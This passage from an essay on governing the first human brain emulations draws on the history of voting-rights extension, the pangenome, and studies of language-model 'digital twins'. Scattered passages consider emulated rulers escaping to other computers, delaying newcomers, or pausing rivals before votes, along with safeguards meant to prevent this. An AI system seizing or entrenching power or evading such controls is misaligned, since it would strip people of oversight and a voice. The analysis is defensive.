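Some of the proposer's other comments suggest a better answer. The proposer thought that extra resources would bring diminishing returns for most of their own wishes, so they wouldn't need whole galaxies to be satisfied. If the first ten emulations controlled enough resources for a trillion good lives, providing for all 8 billion people alive today would take 0.8% of those resources, and the ten wouldn't have to be unusually generous to give that up.

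This is a reason to expect generosity, but generous rulers can still refuse to share power. If ten rulers admit 90 other people as equals, each ruler's share of the vote falls from 10% to 1%, however rich they all are. The ten might give everybody a comfortable life as an emulation but never a vote, or they might not even provide that life. Feygin and colleagues worry that emulation could turn from a safety project into something for the wealthy, and then into the only way to survive on a ruined planet. They ask whether everyone should have access at that point, but don't answer.

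Waiting also gives the first group a large head start. If its members ran at ten times human speed and the second group arrived after five calendar years, the first group would already have 50 years of experience running things. Even with equal votes, the newcomers would depend on the first group for advice, and perhaps for computers.

### Why elites have shared the vote

The history of voting rights is probably the best evidence on whether a small group with power will let other people in. Acemoglu and Robinson's *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) argues that nineteenth-century elites gave poorer men the vote mainly to prevent revolution.

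In their model, a rich elite holds power, and a poor majority can overthrow it only in occasional periods of unrest. In quiet periods the elite pays no taxes and gives the poor nothing. During unrest it can keep power and pay the poor for as long as the threat lasts, or extend the vote, which lets the poor set taxes from then on.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a poor person gets 10 a year without any redistribution and 15 with as much as taxes can provide. A revolution would destroy some wealth and leave each poor person with 13 a year. If unrest is possible in only one year out of ten, an elite that keeps power will pay out only in those years, and the poor will average 10.5. They would do better to revolt, so the elite has to give them the vote, which secures them 15 every year. If unrest is possible in eight years out of ten, the payments average 14. The poor accept them, and the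 elite stays in power. (This ignores the fact that people usually prefer money sooner.)

So a constant threat can produce less democracy than a rare one. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, set up a welfare state before it had full democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote earlier. In *Conquered or Granted?*, Przeworski (2009) objects that Germany introduced broad male suffrage when it unified, and cites research showing that its early insurance programmes redistributed very little. In *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies*, Castañeda Dower, Finkel and colleagues (2016) found that reforms in tsarist Russia gave peasants less representation in districts with more frequent unrest, as the model predicts, but that the redistribution that followed didn't fit the idea that representation works as a commitment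 to redistribute.

The broader claim, that poor people mostly had to force their way in, has more support. Riots and mass protests came before Britain's reform of 1832, and Sweden and Germany became fully democratic amid the turmoil at the end of the First World War. Przeworski analysed suffrage extensions around the world and concluded that the poorer classes fought their way in. A famous quotation from Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the 1832 reform, is shakier evidence. Acemoglu and Robinson quote him as saying that he wanted to prevent the need for revolution, but Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that they misinterpreted him.

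### When the people left out pose no threat

If the poor could never revolt, the elite in Acemoglu and Robinson's model would give them neither votes nor money. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) notes that Acemoglu and Robinson later corrected their paper's main proposition. But this result still follows from the model's set-up, because sharing power would raise the elite's taxes and give them nothing in return.

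*Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (Lizzeri and Persico, 2004) describes how an elite might widen the vote without any threat. Suppose a town has 100 voters and a politician has £1,000 to spend. He can build a sewer worth £5 to every voter, or give £25 each to the 40 voters who are undecided. The favours win him more support, so the other 60 voters get nothing. If the town extends the vote to 900 more people and 400 of the 1,000 voters are undecided, the favours are worth only £2.50 each, less than the sewer's £5, so he builds the sewer. The 60 voters who used to get nothing therefore gain from extending the vote, and they are a majority of the original 100.

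Britain fits this fairly well. Its industrial cities badly needed clean water and drains, and cholera spread from poor districts to rich ones. As the vote widened, local government's share of public spending rose from 17% in 1790 to 41% in 1890, while spending on poor relief fell as a share of the economy. Lizzeri and Persico's explanation doesn't depend on fear of revolution, though they don't claim that it played no part.

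The first emulations would have much less reason to widen the vote, since they couldn't catch cholera from anybody. *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* groups the cholera account with others in which an elite widens the vote because it can't pay for a valuable project by itself. A group of emulations that needed more workers could make copies of its own members. It might want outsiders for their different ideas, but it could employ them without giving them a vote.

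Women's suffrage is more encouraging, since women gained the vote in many countries without threatening a revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson think changing social values were the main reason in Britain. Teele (2020), in *Women & the Vote*, gives more weight to party competition. She looks at countries that gave some men the vote before women, about 44% of the total. There, politicians in close contests supported reform when they expected to win women's votes. Women's movements put the issue on the agenda and gave parties a way to reach the new voters. Left-wing, centrist and conservative leaders were about equally likely to be in office when women gained the vote.

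Parties that extend the vote for this reason choose who gets it. Norway's first reform, in 1907, admitted only women with property, and Britain's 1918 reform admitted only older, wealthier women. Extending the vote can also take more than a century. Switzerland gave men a lasting right to vote in 1848 and women in 1971. Swiss men presumably cared about their wives and daughters throughout that time, so kindness towards the people left out doesn't guarantee them a vote.

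| Explanation | If outsiders pose no threat | How it applies to the first emulations |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of revolt | Insiders keep power | Works only while outsiders can still stop them |
| Better public services | Insiders share power if most of them gain | Weak, because they wouldn't need the same services |
| Party competition | Insiders share power if a party expects new supporters | Possible if they hold real elections and can't just copy their allies |
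| Changed values | Insiders share power eventually | Depends on the templates and on how their values drift |

Selectors can influence the last two rows. They could choose templates from rival factions, so that each side had a reason to bring in more people. Ten like-minded friends might lack that reason, because they might have nobody to compete with. Limits on copying would be essential, because a faction that can make 1,000 loyal copies doesn't need to win over strangers. Teele also finds that in 28% of countries a conqueror or colonial ruler imposed women's suffrage, but if the first emulations become the strongest power in the world, nobody will be able to force them to widen the group.

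### Making the promise harder to break

Before the first scan, biological people control the scanners, the computers and the electricity. They would probably lose that control over time, so their position is much like that of the poor during a brief period of unrest. Acemoglu and Robinson's model implies that people in this position should insist on a share of power while the threat is real, rather than accept a promise of payments later.

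A project could choose the next 1,000 people to emulate before scanning the first ten, and keep the scanners under the control of people who would never be emulated. It could also limit how much the emulations were copied and how fast they ran until the last planned batch had started. If the first group's permission to run expired unless the next batch began on schedule, its members would have a strong reason to keep to the plan. None of these measures would restrain a group that had already escaped to other computers, so the early stages should be short.

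Some reasons to delay are legitimate. If the first emulations developed a mental illness that nobody had predicted, for example, scanning another 1,000 people on schedule would be cruel. An outside body should be able to postpone a batch, but the first group should not, since it would gain from every delay. The group would have an especially good excuse if a rival were building inhuman minds designed only for intelligence, because it could then argue, perhaps correctly, that newcomers would slow it down.

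Newcomers would also need protection against losing their places. Elites have sometimes taken the vote back, though Acemoglu and Robinson assume they can't. France gave all men the vote after its 1848 revolution, and restrictions introduced in 1850 took it from 2.8 million of them. Whoever controlled the computers could exclude an emulation even more easily, by pausing it before a vote, so control of the computers has to be shared more widely as the group grows.

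Emulations confined to technical work would be in the opposite position, because they would be the ones without a vote and might well pose a threat. If the history of working-class men is any guide, biological people would eventually give them the vote. A project that chose its researchers only for their technical skill could therefore be choosing future voters, and perhaps future rulers.

### The human reference genome

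Geneticists have already started with a narrow sample of humanity and widened it later. A reference genome is a standard DNA sequence that researchers compare other people's DNA with. The Human Genome Project recruited a group of volunteers for its reference genome, partly because a larger group made it harder to identify anyone, as Feygin and colleagues explain. But about 70% of the sequence came from one anonymous donor, largely because laboratories found the collection of DNA fragments made from his sample especially good to work with.

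The same could easily happen with emulation. If one of ten scans came out much better than the others, the operators would naturally run more copies of that person, even if nobody had planned to favour anyone.

The first draft of the human genome came out in 2001. In 2023 an international consortium published a draft pangenome, a reference that combines many people's DNA. It drew on 47 people of varied ancestry and added about 119 million letters of DNA missing from the existing reference. Until then, researchers comparing patients with the old reference could miss variants it didn't contain. Much of the delay was technical, since cheap and accurate ways to read long stretches of DNA took years to develop.

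Widening the reference genome took two decades, even though a DNA sequence can't block additions and its main donor gained no power over the scientists. Emulated rulers could refuse to add anyone, or decide that the existing group was diverse enough.

### Language models as stand-ins for the public

The cheapest way to include more people would be to imitate them with a language model. The first emulations could ask thousands of simulated people questions to learn what people around the world think, and get answers within minutes. An outside assembly could use the same method to check the emulations' claims about public opinion.

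In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues tried this with 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewed each person for two hours about their life and views. The researchers then gave a language model the transcript and asked it to answer survey questions as that person would. The simulated people matched the real ones on about 69% of questions from a long-running national survey. The real people matched their own answers only 81% of the time when they retook the survey two weeks later, so the simulations were about 85% as accurate as the people themselves. The simulations' accuracy also varied less across racial and political groups than that of simulations based only on demographic details.

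Later tests had worse results. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies comparing people who had already answered hundreds of questions with simulated versions of them. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between a person's answers and their simulation's was only about 0.2 on average, so the simulations captured roughly 4% of the variation between people. The simulations also varied less than the real people did, and were more accurate for people who were educated, well paid and politically moderate. A vetted group already has too many people like that, so consulting these simulations would tend to repeat its bias.

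Simulating people from their group membership alone has another problem. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 identities. When asked to answer as a member of a group, the models often gave answers closer to what outsiders thought about the group than to what members said about themselves. They also made members of a group seem too alike. That is a serious fault in a substitute for a representative panel, because the point of the panel is to hear from people whom outsiders misunderstand.

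Newer models may well predict people better than the ones in these tests, but even a very accurate one would be predicting answers to questions like those people had already faced. Nobody has yet had to decide how many copies of a person there should be. A simulated citizen also can't withdraw support, organise a protest or switch anything off. If emulations consulted only simulated people, real people would gain no power, and whoever chose the model and wrote its instructions could influence the result.

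Simulations could still help find objections the emulations hadn't thought of, or test whether a question was confusing. But it would be better to ask real people about the decision itself, even if fast emulations found the wait tedious.
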